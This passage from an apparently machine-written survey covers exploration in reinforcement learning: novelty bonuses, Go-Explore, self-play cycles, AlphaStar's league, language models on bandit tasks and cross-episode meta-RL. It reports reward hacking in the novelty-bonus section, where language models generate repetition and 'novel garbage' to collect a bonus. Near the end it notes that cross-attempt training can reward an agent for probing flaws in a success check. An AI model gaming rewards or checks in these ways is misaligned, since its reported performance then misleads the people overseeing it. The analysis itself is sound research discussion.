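RND avoids this problem because its target network always produces the same output for the same screen. But once the RND agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus for them high.

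Another remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error after a new observation. An agent watching static keeps making large errors but no progress, so it gets no reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Learning progress takes a lot of computation to measure. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new version but still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

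RND also did little to help with decisions whose benefits come much later. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and the agent must open the two final doors to finish it. It has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh that reward, so the agent rarely stumbled on the right strategy.

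### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two further reasons why agents with novelty bonuses get stuck.

They call the first one detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one, using up the bonus along the way. It then happens to enter the eastern maze, finds plenty of bonus there and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers a bonus, but the path to it no longer does. The agent may also have forgotten the route, because training on the eastern maze has overwritten what its network had learned. The agent then loses a promising area because it visited once and left too early.

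Derailment, in contrast, comes from the random actions that agents use to explore. An agent may need a long, precise sequence of moves to return to a promising place. If it takes a random action on 1% of steps, and any such action ruins the attempt, it will complete a 300-step route only about 5% of the time. Less randomness would make the return more reliable, but the agent would also explore less once it got there.

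### Returning first, then exploring

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues developed at Uber AI Labs, separates returning to a known place from exploring beyond it. The algorithm keeps an archive of places the agent has reached, with the best route to each. It picks a place from the archive, returns there without any random actions, and only then explores. It adds any new places to the archive so that it can't lose track of them.

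To keep the archive manageable, Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells. The 2019 version shrank each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and put screens that then looked identical in the same cell. Every cell always has some chance of being selected.

The easiest way to return is to load a saved game state, which takes no playing skill. The result is a recorded sequence of actions that may fail if anything in the game changes. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to imitate the best recordings while the game randomly repeats some actions.

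Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, report these average scores for Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best under comparable test conditions was 11,618:

| How the algorithm defines a cell | How it returns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken screen | Loads a saved state | 43,791 |
| Position, room, level and keys | Loads a saved state | 1,731,645 |
| Position, room, level and keys | Plays its way back | 97,728 |

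The second score is above the human world record of 1.2 million, but people had to tell the algorithm which features of the game matter. The third version trains a policy to follow the stored route, so it needs no saved states. Its score far exceeds the previous best and was still rising when training ended, so remembering and returning are useful even without the ability to load a saved game. An agent that can't jump back to an earlier moment, such as a robot outside a simulator, would have to learn how to return.

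The same researchers tested a simulated robot arm that received a reward only for placing an object on the correct shelf. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves. An agent with a count-based bonus and the same definition of a cell found none, even with 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore. It earned a bonus for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this failure to derailment. But Go-Explore differs from that agent in both its archive and its way of returning to earlier states, so the comparison alone can't show how much of the failure was due to derailment and how much to detachment.

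### Novelty bonuses for language models

Researchers have since tried similar bonuses when training language models on problems where a program can check the final answer. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as new, because a long written solution almost never recurs word for word. *CDE* (2025) reports sorting solutions into bins using numerical summaries of their text and counting how many fell into each bin. The solutions clustered in neighbouring bins, and the counts did not separate different kinds of reasoning.

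Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, estimated the counts with simulated coin tosses. Each time a state (the text written so far) occurs, the program tosses 20 coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results. The network can learn the tosses exactly if the state has occurred only once, but after many occurrences its best prediction for each coin is the average of that coin's tosses, which is close to 0. The average of the network's squared outputs is therefore roughly 1/N, where N is the number of times the state has occurred, and the researchers built their bonus from the square root of that average.

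They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling eight solutions per problem. The model's solutions came to include meaningless repetition, unnecessary blocks of code and rare characters, which Zhang and colleagues say it generated solely to chase the bonus. They added a filter that removed the bonus from such text, along with others that limited the bonus to sustained passages of unusually high novelty. These are the averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 256 depending on the benchmark:

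| Training | Average success per attempt | At least one success in k attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 40.5% | 65.8% |
| Bonus without the filter for irrelevant text | 38.9% | 63.8% |
| Bonus with all filters | 42.2% | 67.4% |

The bonus produced modest gains with that filter, but worse results than no bonus without it. One of the largest gains was on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, where the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 50% to 60%, or three more problems.

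Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, applied RND to the internal activations of three small language models. When they gave the bonus to all solutions, training became unstable because a model could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage". A language model can make its own noise, like the agent that could change the television's channel. So they gave the bonus only to correct solutions and set the rewards so that any correct solution earned more than any incorrect one.

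That rule removes the reward for garbage, but it also means that the model gets no bonus on a problem it never solves. Zhang and colleagues' method has the same limit because it caps the bonus at half the size of the learning signal from correctness, a signal that is zero when all eight solutions fail. When every attempt at a problem fails, neither bonus can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, the same difficulty that made Montezuma's Revenge so hard.

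Even a bonus restricted to correct solutions had side effects. When Punjwani and Goldblum added it to ordinary training, the model's solutions became more varied, but its mathematical accuracy fell slightly and it did worse on tests of general knowledge. The reward covered only mathematics, so it provided no signal for correcting losses in other areas.

They solved this by training two copies of the model. An "explorer" trains with the novelty bonus. A filter then keeps only the explorer's correct solutions that finish within the length limit and contain no repetitive loops, and selects the shortest one for each problem. A "student" learns from at most 500 of these and then trains on correctness alone, so it never receives the bonus. Like Go-Explore, the method searches first and then trains a reliable policy on the results.

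Punjwani and Goldblum divided 300 training steps between the copies, 200 for the explorer and 100 for the student. The student had higher average accuracy in mathematics than a model trained for four times as many steps without a novelty bonus, and it avoided the loss of general knowledge. Results improved further when they spread the same budget over several explorers and rounds, but began to decline beyond three explorers and four rounds.

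## Rewards that depend on an opponent: cycles in self-play

The reward for an action can change because an opponent changes, just as a novelty bonus shrinks as an agent gets to know a place. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, usually recent ones, and gets a reward for winning. This method produced some of the strongest programs for backgammon, chess and Go, but in other games it can make an agent cycle through the same few strategies forever. The boats in the earlier cases circled because a fixed reward made the loop worth repeating. In self-play, a strategy no longer gives the agent an advantage once the opponent has it too, so the agent gets more reward by switching to the next one.

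### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors through self-play, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first version always plays rock, and each later version trains against the one before it. The second learns to play paper, which wins every game. The third learns scissors, and the fourth learns rock, so it plays exactly as the first did.

Each version always beats the one before, and the training reward rises from 0 to 1 in every round. But against an opponent that plays each move a third of the time, every version averages exactly 0. The agent already finds the best reply in each round, so more exploration would only speed up the cycle.

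### Transitive and cyclic games

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) worked out when self-play leads to real improvement. They considered games in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. The function φ(v, w) measures how well agent v does against agent w, such as v's probability of winning minus one half.

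A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, an agent that beats the latest version also beats every version that the latest one could beat. A game is cyclic if every agent v's score φ(v, w) averages to zero over all possible opponents w. Any gain against some opponents comes with an equal loss against others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game of this form is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

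Self-play depends on the transitive part. It has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent because the opponent improves with the agent. In the Elo system used for chess, the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. In a simple version, an agent that moves from level with its opponent to one unit ahead raises its win rate from 50% to 73%. An agent already six units ahead gains less than 0.2 percentage points from another unit, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

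Self-play can fail to improve skill when a game rewards both skill and a style that beats the opponent's, a combination that *A-PSRO* (2023) describes as typical of real games. Suppose an agent's reward is its skill minus its opponent's, plus 1 if its style beats the opponent's and minus 1 if its style loses. Each new version can either improve its skill by 0.1 or change its style. Against the previous version, improving skill earns 0.1 and switching to the winning style earns 1. Self-play therefore changes the style every time and never improves the skill, which would help against every opponent.

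### Answering all past opponents

In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each new version plays whatever does best on average against all the versions before it, not just the latest one.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version plays rock and ties between equally good moves go to the previous choice, the versions play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. The current strategy keeps changing, but each run makes up a shrinking share of the record. After 100 runs, or 14,851 versions, the record is 34.0% rock, 32.7% paper and 33.3% scissors. An opponent that knows these shares would average a payoff of less than 0.01 per game against a version drawn at random from the record.

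The shares approach one third each. This mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can beat it on average. But the agent benefits only if it plays the mixture, for instance by picking one of its past versions at random before each game. If the designer kept only the newest version, the agent would always play rock, and an opponent could beat it every time.

Fictitious play also solves the problem with skill and style. Once the three styles have nearly equal shares of the record, changing style earns almost nothing on average, so improving skill becomes the better choice.

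Balduzzi and colleagues tested these ideas on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to find. For example, a split of 5, 5 and 0 beats 0, 4 and 6, which beats 6, 0 and 4, which beats 5, 5 and 0. Under a fixed computing budget, the final self-play agent did worse than populations of agents trained against past versions.

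But when the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play slightly outperformed both fictitious play and a related method that trains against the equilibrium mixture of past agents. In a second game, it still came last, but by a smaller margin. So much of self-play's disadvantage in Blotto came from discarding its old versions. The best method in both games trained each useful agent only against opponents it already beat or tied with. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that training rock to stop losing to paper would make it more like scissors, and the population would lose variety.

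### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. At the end of each match, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. During training, it could also earn rewards for following a strategy taken from human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that agents trained by plain self-play learn fast but may cycle through strategies indefinitely, because the game has a vast number of strategies and counter-strategies.

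They therefore trained twelve agents together in a league. The league regularly saved frozen copies of them as new opponents, and had almost 900 players after 44 days. The agents learned in the same way but had different opponents:

- Three **main agents**, one for each of the game's three races, had to become good against everybody. They played 35% of their matches in self-play and 50% against past players of all kinds. The remaining 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
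- Three **main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the main agents and played only against them or their past versions. After succeeding or running out of time, they went back to a starting policy learned from human games.
- Six **league exploiters** looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They sometimes went back to the starting policy too.

An exploiter earns its reward by finding a weakness in the main agents, so it does not need to be a good all-round player. The main agents then have to fix that weakness to keep winning.

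The league also chose past opponents by difficulty. Fictitious play picks them all equally often, which wastes many matches on players the agent almost always beats. In what Vinyals and colleagues call prioritised fictitious self-play, an opponent's chance of selection is instead proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly the choice favours hard ones. With p = 1 and three opponents that the agent beats 100%, 80% and 30% of the time, it would play the first one never, the second in 22% of matches and the third in 78%. This also changes what counts as success. An agent that beats 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth has an average win rate of 99%, but under this rule all its matches are against the one it can't beat.

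Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in smaller experiments with one map, one race and no exploiters. They rated the agents against a fixed set of test opponents. They measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
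| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play's rating was only 21 points below that of the best method and 376 above that of fictitious play, which was much slower to produce a strong player within the limited training time. But an average of 46% means that, for at least part of the training, some past version beat the current one more often than not. Cycling and ordinary forgetting would each cause this, and training against past opponents helps with both.

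Exploiters made a larger difference. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Human data mattered even more. The rating was 149 without it, 1,020 when training started from a policy that imitated people, and 1,540 when further measures also kept the agent close to human strategies throughout training. The league rewarded agents for countering many strategies, but they were unlikely to discover most of those strategies by random exploration.

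Strategies in the full league still cycled, but the main agents mostly improved without cycling. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. Each player in a cycle had to beat the next at least 70% of the time. Training included more exploiters than main agents, but that does not explain the difference. Even if main agents made up only a tenth of the 900 players, about 1 in 600 of their possible trios would be cycles, compared with about 1 in 40 for the whole league.

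The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It played them anonymously, so they had little chance to study it and look for a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against opponents who played it repeatedly.

### Self-play with language models

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, without training it, to write programs for Core War. In this 1984 game, programs share one computer memory, and each is written to make the others crash. In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly rewrote candidate programs, a simulator scored them against earlier champions, and the best one became the next champion.

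A cycle occurs when program a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. In one experiment, making each new program face up to ten past champions instead of only the latest reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

The programs improved even when they faced only the latest champion. In all versions of the experiment, later champions beat or tied with a larger share of 317 human-written programs, which the researchers had not used to score candidates in these runs. Cycles and progress can therefore occur together, as expected in a game with both transitive and cyclic parts. But even the runs with a single opponent had some memory, because each round's search started from a collection that included all the earlier champions.

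*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having each one play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and adjusting its weights according to who won. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no benchmark problems. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

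At training steps 16, 128 and 384, the model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier. These steady rates are weak evidence of the continued learning that Liu and colleagues infer from them. A model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games, and so might one that was slowly cycling. The benchmark gains are better evidence of progress because the benchmarks do not change with the model. Ruling out cycles in the games themselves would require testing the model against much older versions too.

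Liu and colleagues also saw a different failure, which they call thinking collapse. In one version of the training, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%. They prevented this by comparing each result with the average for the same game and side. If the first player in tic-tac-toe usually wins, a win from that side is weak evidence that the model played well. Without the correction, training rewards the model for moving first, and the resulting noise can push it towards a poor strategy.

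In another form of self-play, a model writes problems as well as solving them. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that without a filter on the data, this training collapsed irreversibly, however the reward was designed. The same happened with a small artificial programming language, so the cause was not specific to ordinary code. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the model's choices became less varied during training, though more slowly when the researchers stopped training the part that wrote the problems. In these experiments, the model risked settling too early or breaking down, and training against more past opponents would not obviously prevent either.

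### When mixing is the right answer

An agent that keeps changing its move in rock-paper-scissors may be playing perfectly. If it picks each move at random with probability one third, no opponent can gain an advantage. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order also uses each move equally often, but an opponent that works out the order can win every game. To tell the two agents apart, an observer has to check whether the next move is predictable.

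Whether mixing is worthwhile depends on the opponent. If the opponent always plays rock, the random mixture earns 0 per game on average and paper earns 1, so the agent should settle on paper. But an agent that settles on any single move will eventually lose to an opponent that adapts.

The reward alone does little to keep an agent at the right mixture of moves. When an opponent plays each move a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all earn 0 on average, so an agent that drifts towards rock loses nothing until the opponent responds. Training therefore needs either opponents that punish the drift, such as AlphaStar's exploiters, or a record of past strategies that the agent keeps drawing on when it plays.

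## Language models facing bandit problems, and training across several attempts

The self-play agents changed strategy because training kept adjusting their weights. A language model in everyday use has fixed weights, so it can respond to a failure only through in-context adaptation. Bandit problems are a convenient test of this because they require no special knowledge and an observer can see exactly when the model switches.

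### A bandit in a prompt

In early 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their simplest prompt, they described five buttons with unknown payout rates, listed every earlier press with its reward, and asked the model to choose the next button. A program then drew the reward, added it to the list and sent the longer prompt back, so 100 rounds took 100 queries.

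The researchers varied this prompt in five ways. They could present the arms as advertisements, hint that the model should balance exploration and exploitation, replace the list with each arm's number of pulls and average reward, ask for a probability distribution over the arms instead of one choice, or ask the model to reason before answering. Each change could be used or left out, which gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts.

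The payout rates were the same as in their tests of the bandit rules. Because the best arm was only slightly better than the others, it takes many long runs to tell a good agent from a bad one by its reward, so the researchers relied on two other measures:

- The **suffix failure frequency** is the share of runs in which the agent never chooses the best arm from a given round onwards. As with the greedy rule, longer runs are unlikely to fix the problem.
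- The **minimum fraction** is the share of rounds that go to the least-chosen arm, averaged over the runs. Multiplied by the number of arms, it equals 1 if the agent spreads its choices perfectly evenly. It should fall as the agent learns which arms pay less.

These are some of the results after 100 rounds, with ten runs for each GPT-4 prompt. Rewards are scaled so that always playing the best arm would earn 1 on average, and always playing one of the others would earn 0.

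| Agent | Never chose the best arm in the second half | Minimum fraction × 5 | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, simplest prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, simplest prompt, answering with a distribution | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 with a hint, averages and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

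With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had the highest median reward in the table, although half of its runs abandoned the best arm. Some of the other runs settled on that arm very early, and 100 rounds were too few to reveal the losses. When runs lasted 500 rounds, more than 60% ended in suffix failure, and the average reward was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

This resembles the greedy rule after early bad luck, but GPT-4 was not simply following that rule. With the simplest prompt, it chose the arm with the best average in only about half of rounds.

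Only the last prompt in the table led to good exploration, and it needed a reminder at the end to reason. When the researchers asked for reasoning only at the start, three of ten runs were suffix failures. In 40 longer runs, the successful prompt led to suffix failures 3% of the time, compared with 12% when the model saw the raw list of results instead of the averages. GPT-4 therefore explored reliably only when other software summarized the results for it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that this may not be possible in harder tasks, where an agent may face the same choice only a few times.

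### Reading the evidence and gathering it

An agent can fail at a bandit problem because it gathers too little evidence or because it misreads the evidence it has. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) separately tests how well language models gather evidence and how well they interpret it.

To test exploitation, the researchers gave models a finished history with the same number of results for each of five arms, and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, especially when the history was long or the averages were close. A later version of the study added GPT-5-mini, which was always right. Part of the failure in 2024 therefore came from misreading the history, a problem newer models have overcome in simple cases.

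The models did less well when the best arm depended on the situation, such as when the right film to recommend depends on the user. In one test with situations and actions described in words, a simple linear regression chose correctly about 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 did worse, even though the true relationship was not linear.

For exploration, Harris and Slivkins used language models to suggest a few candidates from a very large set of options, such as possible titles for a research abstract. An ordinary bandit algorithm could then choose among those candidates. This worked much better than methods without a language model.

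### Greediness, copying and the rule not followed

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found three causes of poor exploration in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

The first was greediness. Given ten arms and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65% of the arms on average, and the smallest tried 40%. After about ten rounds, the models rarely tried a new arm and mostly returned to the best one they had found.

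The second was copying. The researchers wrote histories in which one arm appeared repeatedly. The smallest model chose that arm up to 96% of the time, even when the arm gave a low reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was greedy instead. Schmied and colleagues suggest that copying is left over from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text.

The third was a gap between knowing and doing. The researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate every arm's score and act on the result. Its calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. But in those cases it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring arm it had already tried.

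When the researchers made the agent try every arm once at the start, the largest model came close to UCB's performance. It could use the information from those trials but did not collect it unprompted.

After reinforcement learning on bandit problems, the smallest model had lower regret and tried about half of the arms. Adding a reward of 1 each time it tried a new arm raised this share to 70%.

But lower regret does not guarantee better exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that training on bandits lowered a language model's regret but made it more likely to abandon the best arm for good. These findings are compatible because a model can try more arms once and still fail to return to a good arm after a bad result. Committing early can also increase average reward, even if it goes wrong in some runs, when only the total over a few hundred rounds counts.

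### What newer models do

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a wide range of models on a four-button task. One button shows red with probability 0.9, and the other three each show red with probability 0.5. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the unusual one, and only that final answer counts.

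The best possible strategy succeeds 67.8% of the time. People succeeded about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. The researchers also calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player had collected. Longer reasoning cut the models' losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. Every model was worse than people at collecting evidence. The best strategy in this task is to press the available button that currently looks most likely to be the unusual one, so this result does not mean that the models should have tried more buttons.

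*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) used a task closer to laboratory work. The agent has 60 measurements to find the highest-value candidate among 160,000. Each measurement has a random error of about 7%, so the agent has to divide its measurements between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Only 7% of the candidates work, and the program rejects orders for the rest. The score is the true value of the candidate the agent names at the end, with a maximum of 8.76.

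For comparison, a simple script re-tested its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tried changing one letter in that candidate's four-letter code. These are the results on an artificial dataset and on data from a real protein, with its labels scrambled so that models could not rely on memory:

| Agent | Re-tests, artificial | Final pick | Re-tests, protein | Final pick |
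|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The script had an advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests afterwards to suit each dataset. The models also ran without tools. Even so, the first three used most of their measurements on candidates they had already measured. On the protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements.

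Much of this apparent greediness came from a shortage of options. The models had to name each new candidate themselves, and the program rejected most of their suggestions. When Karim and Keon supplied a list of untried candidates, all three models re-tested less. On the protein data, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 closed most of the gap to the script. A summary of past readings, the kind of help GPT-4 had needed in 2024, changed the re-testing share by at most five percentage points.

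Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the artificial data, where it often picked a winner based on one lucky reading. Replacing its last round of orders with re-tests recovered only about a quarter of the resulting loss.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also points to a lack of ability. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore was associated with rarer or more novel choices only once the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. Gemma failed differently, in that it calculated the right choice and then made another.

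### Rewarding one attempt or several

Reinforcement learning usually rewards each episode separately. A failed attempt that reveals how the task works therefore gets no more reward than one that reveals nothing, so training does not favor the more informative attempt.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, instead count the rewards of later attempts at the same task. The return for an action at step t of attempt n is

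G(n, t) = g(n, t) + γ_traj g(n+1) + γ_traj² g(n+2) + …

Here g(n, t) is the ordinary return from that step to the end of the attempt, and g(n+1) is the whole return of the next attempt. The factor γ_traj discounts rewards between attempts, just as γ does between steps.

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task worth 10 and stops once it succeeds. It can guess, which works 30% of the time on each attempt. Or it can spend the first attempt looking around, which always fails but raises its chance on the second attempt to 90%. If only the current attempt counts, guessing is worth 3 at the start and looking around is worth 0. With γ_traj = 0.6, the values are

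guess, and guess again if necessary: 3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 3 = 4.26

look around, then act: 0 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.4

The factor 0.7 is the chance that the agent needs its second attempt. Looking around is now the better strategy, as it is for any γ_traj above about 0.43. It raises the chance of succeeding at least once from 51% to 90%, but lowers the chance of succeeding on the first attempt from 30% to zero. It works only if the harness carries what the agent learned into the second attempt.

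### Meta-reinforcement learning for language agents

Jiang and colleagues based a training method called LaMer on this return. It is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one.

In LaMer, the model gets up to three episodes at a task, each from the same starting position, and the trial ends at the first success. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next episode. The harness adds the earlier actions and reflections to the model's input. A success earns a reward of 10 and a failure earns 0. Training adjusts the weights using the cross-episode return, and it rewards each reflection according to the result of the next episode.

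The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on four kinds of task:

- In **Sokoban**, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back.
- In **MineSweeper**, the player uncovers safe squares by working out where the mines are.
- In **Webshop**, the agent searches a simulated shop for a product that meets a description.
- In **ALFWorld**, the agent carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation.

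They compared LaMer with untrained models, including one that used Reflexion, a method that prompts a model to reflect on its failures. They also compared it with four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. To keep the amount of experience equal, they sampled 24 separate episodes per task for these methods and eight trials of three episodes for LaMer. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt, followed by the percentage solved within three attempts:

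| Method | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, no training | 6.4 / 12.1 | 5.5 / 9.8 | 2.7 / 3.5 |
| PPO | 12.5 / 16.8 | 29.7 / 35.5 | 53.1 / 54.9 |
| RLOO | 13.5 / 18.8 | 48.8 / 51.6 | 67.6 / 69.1 |
| GRPO | 22.9 / 27.0 | 36.3 / 40.4 | 72.9 / 73.0 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 / 44.1 | 52.0 / 55.1 | 73.4 / 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 / 55.9 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 89.1 |

LaMer had less success on first attempts in MineSweeper and Webshop but gained more than it lost on later attempts, as in the numerical example. On its second attempt, LaMer solved 40% of the MineSweeper boards it had failed at first, while GiGPO solved only 6% of the boards it had failed.

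Part of this difference comes from memory, because the ordinary methods in the table had no access to their earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave the GiGPO model the same record and reflections, its success within three attempts rose to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% in Webshop. Memory alone therefore accounts for about a third of LaMer's advantage in Sokoban, about a quarter in MineSweeper and none in Webshop. The rest comes from training across attempts, which changes the reward and gives the model practice in using its memory.

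LaMer's performance also depended on what its memory contained. With only the raw record of earlier attempts, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban tasks, fewer than GiGPO. With only the reflections, it solved 56.4%, and it also did better in the other two tasks than with both the record and the reflections. Rewarding later success helps little if the model can't learn from the earlier failure.

The researchers measured how varied the models' attempts were by sampling several attempts at each task and calculating the entropy of the action sequences. The untrained model had the highest entropy but rarely succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the entropy most, while LaMer preserved more of it.

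An intermediate γ_traj of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, while 0.9 worked best in MineSweeper, where early information is especially useful.

LaMer also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on some kinds of task that neither had trained on. In ALFWorld, it solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because the episodes of a trial have to run one after another.

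### Later tests of the idea

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for LaMer, which was rerun as a baseline for the paper's own method. In the final episode, LaMer was slightly ahead of GiGPO in ALFWorld (90% against 88%), but behind in Sokoban (69% against 72%) and Webshop (70% against 80%). Yang and colleagues let Qwen3-4B write out long reasoning, which Jiang and colleagues had switched off, so this was not an exact replication. They also had an interest in their own method doing better. Still, the results suggest that LaMer's advantage depends on the set-up.

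MAGE also trains across three episodes, but it rewards the change in score from one episode to the next. Before discounting, these changes add up to the score of the last episode, much as potential-based shaping rewards cancel except for the first and last potentials. Early failures therefore don't reduce this total if the last episode succeeds. MAGE reached 77% in Sokoban and 100% in Webshop, so training across attempts still outperformed GiGPO in this comparison, though MAGE's reward differs from LaMer's.

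Lin, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the skill carries over to different games in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026). They trained models on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and rewarded them for the number of successes in three episodes. The models saw their full history and received no separate prompt to reflect. On two new games, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, the trained Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.2. This result is stronger evidence of a general skill than a test on harder versions of the training games, although both new games were short, with only three guesses per episode in Mastermind.

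Researchers have also applied the approach to agents that search for information. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) reports consistent gains over training that rewards only the outcome.

### What a bandit leaves out

In a bandit problem, the agent is given a fixed list of arms, but in a real task it often has to think of the options itself. Karim and Keon's results show how much this can matter. Real options also have meanings, and *Semantic Bandits* (2026) argues that a model's prior associations bias its exploration. This bias can help when the associations are right, as with the paper titles, but it can also lead a model to neglect a good option that sounds unpromising.

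Feedback is usually more informative outside bandit problems. Pulling an arm returns only a number, but a program that crashes may return an error message that rules out a whole class of solutions, so an agent can sometimes learn more from one such failure than from many pulls.

Actions can also change what is possible later. Pulling a bad arm leaves the other arms as they were, while pushing a Sokoban box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. LaMer avoids lasting damage by returning to the same starting position after each failure, but an agent that has emailed a customer can't undo the email. A reward that counts only eventual success doesn't penalize early failures, so a designer training an agent for work that can't be undone would have to make the reward account for the harm they cause.

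Training across attempts also rewards an agent for finding out what earns reward, whether or not that is what the designer wants. If the success check has a flaw, using an early attempt to discover it can increase later reward, just as using that attempt to learn the task can. Lin and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by ignoring the games' partial rewards and counting only completed tasks, but that works only if the completion check is reliable.

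## Tool-using agents that repeat the call that just failed

An error message helps an agent only if the agent then does something different. But agents that use tools often repeat a command that just failed, sometimes several times in a row.

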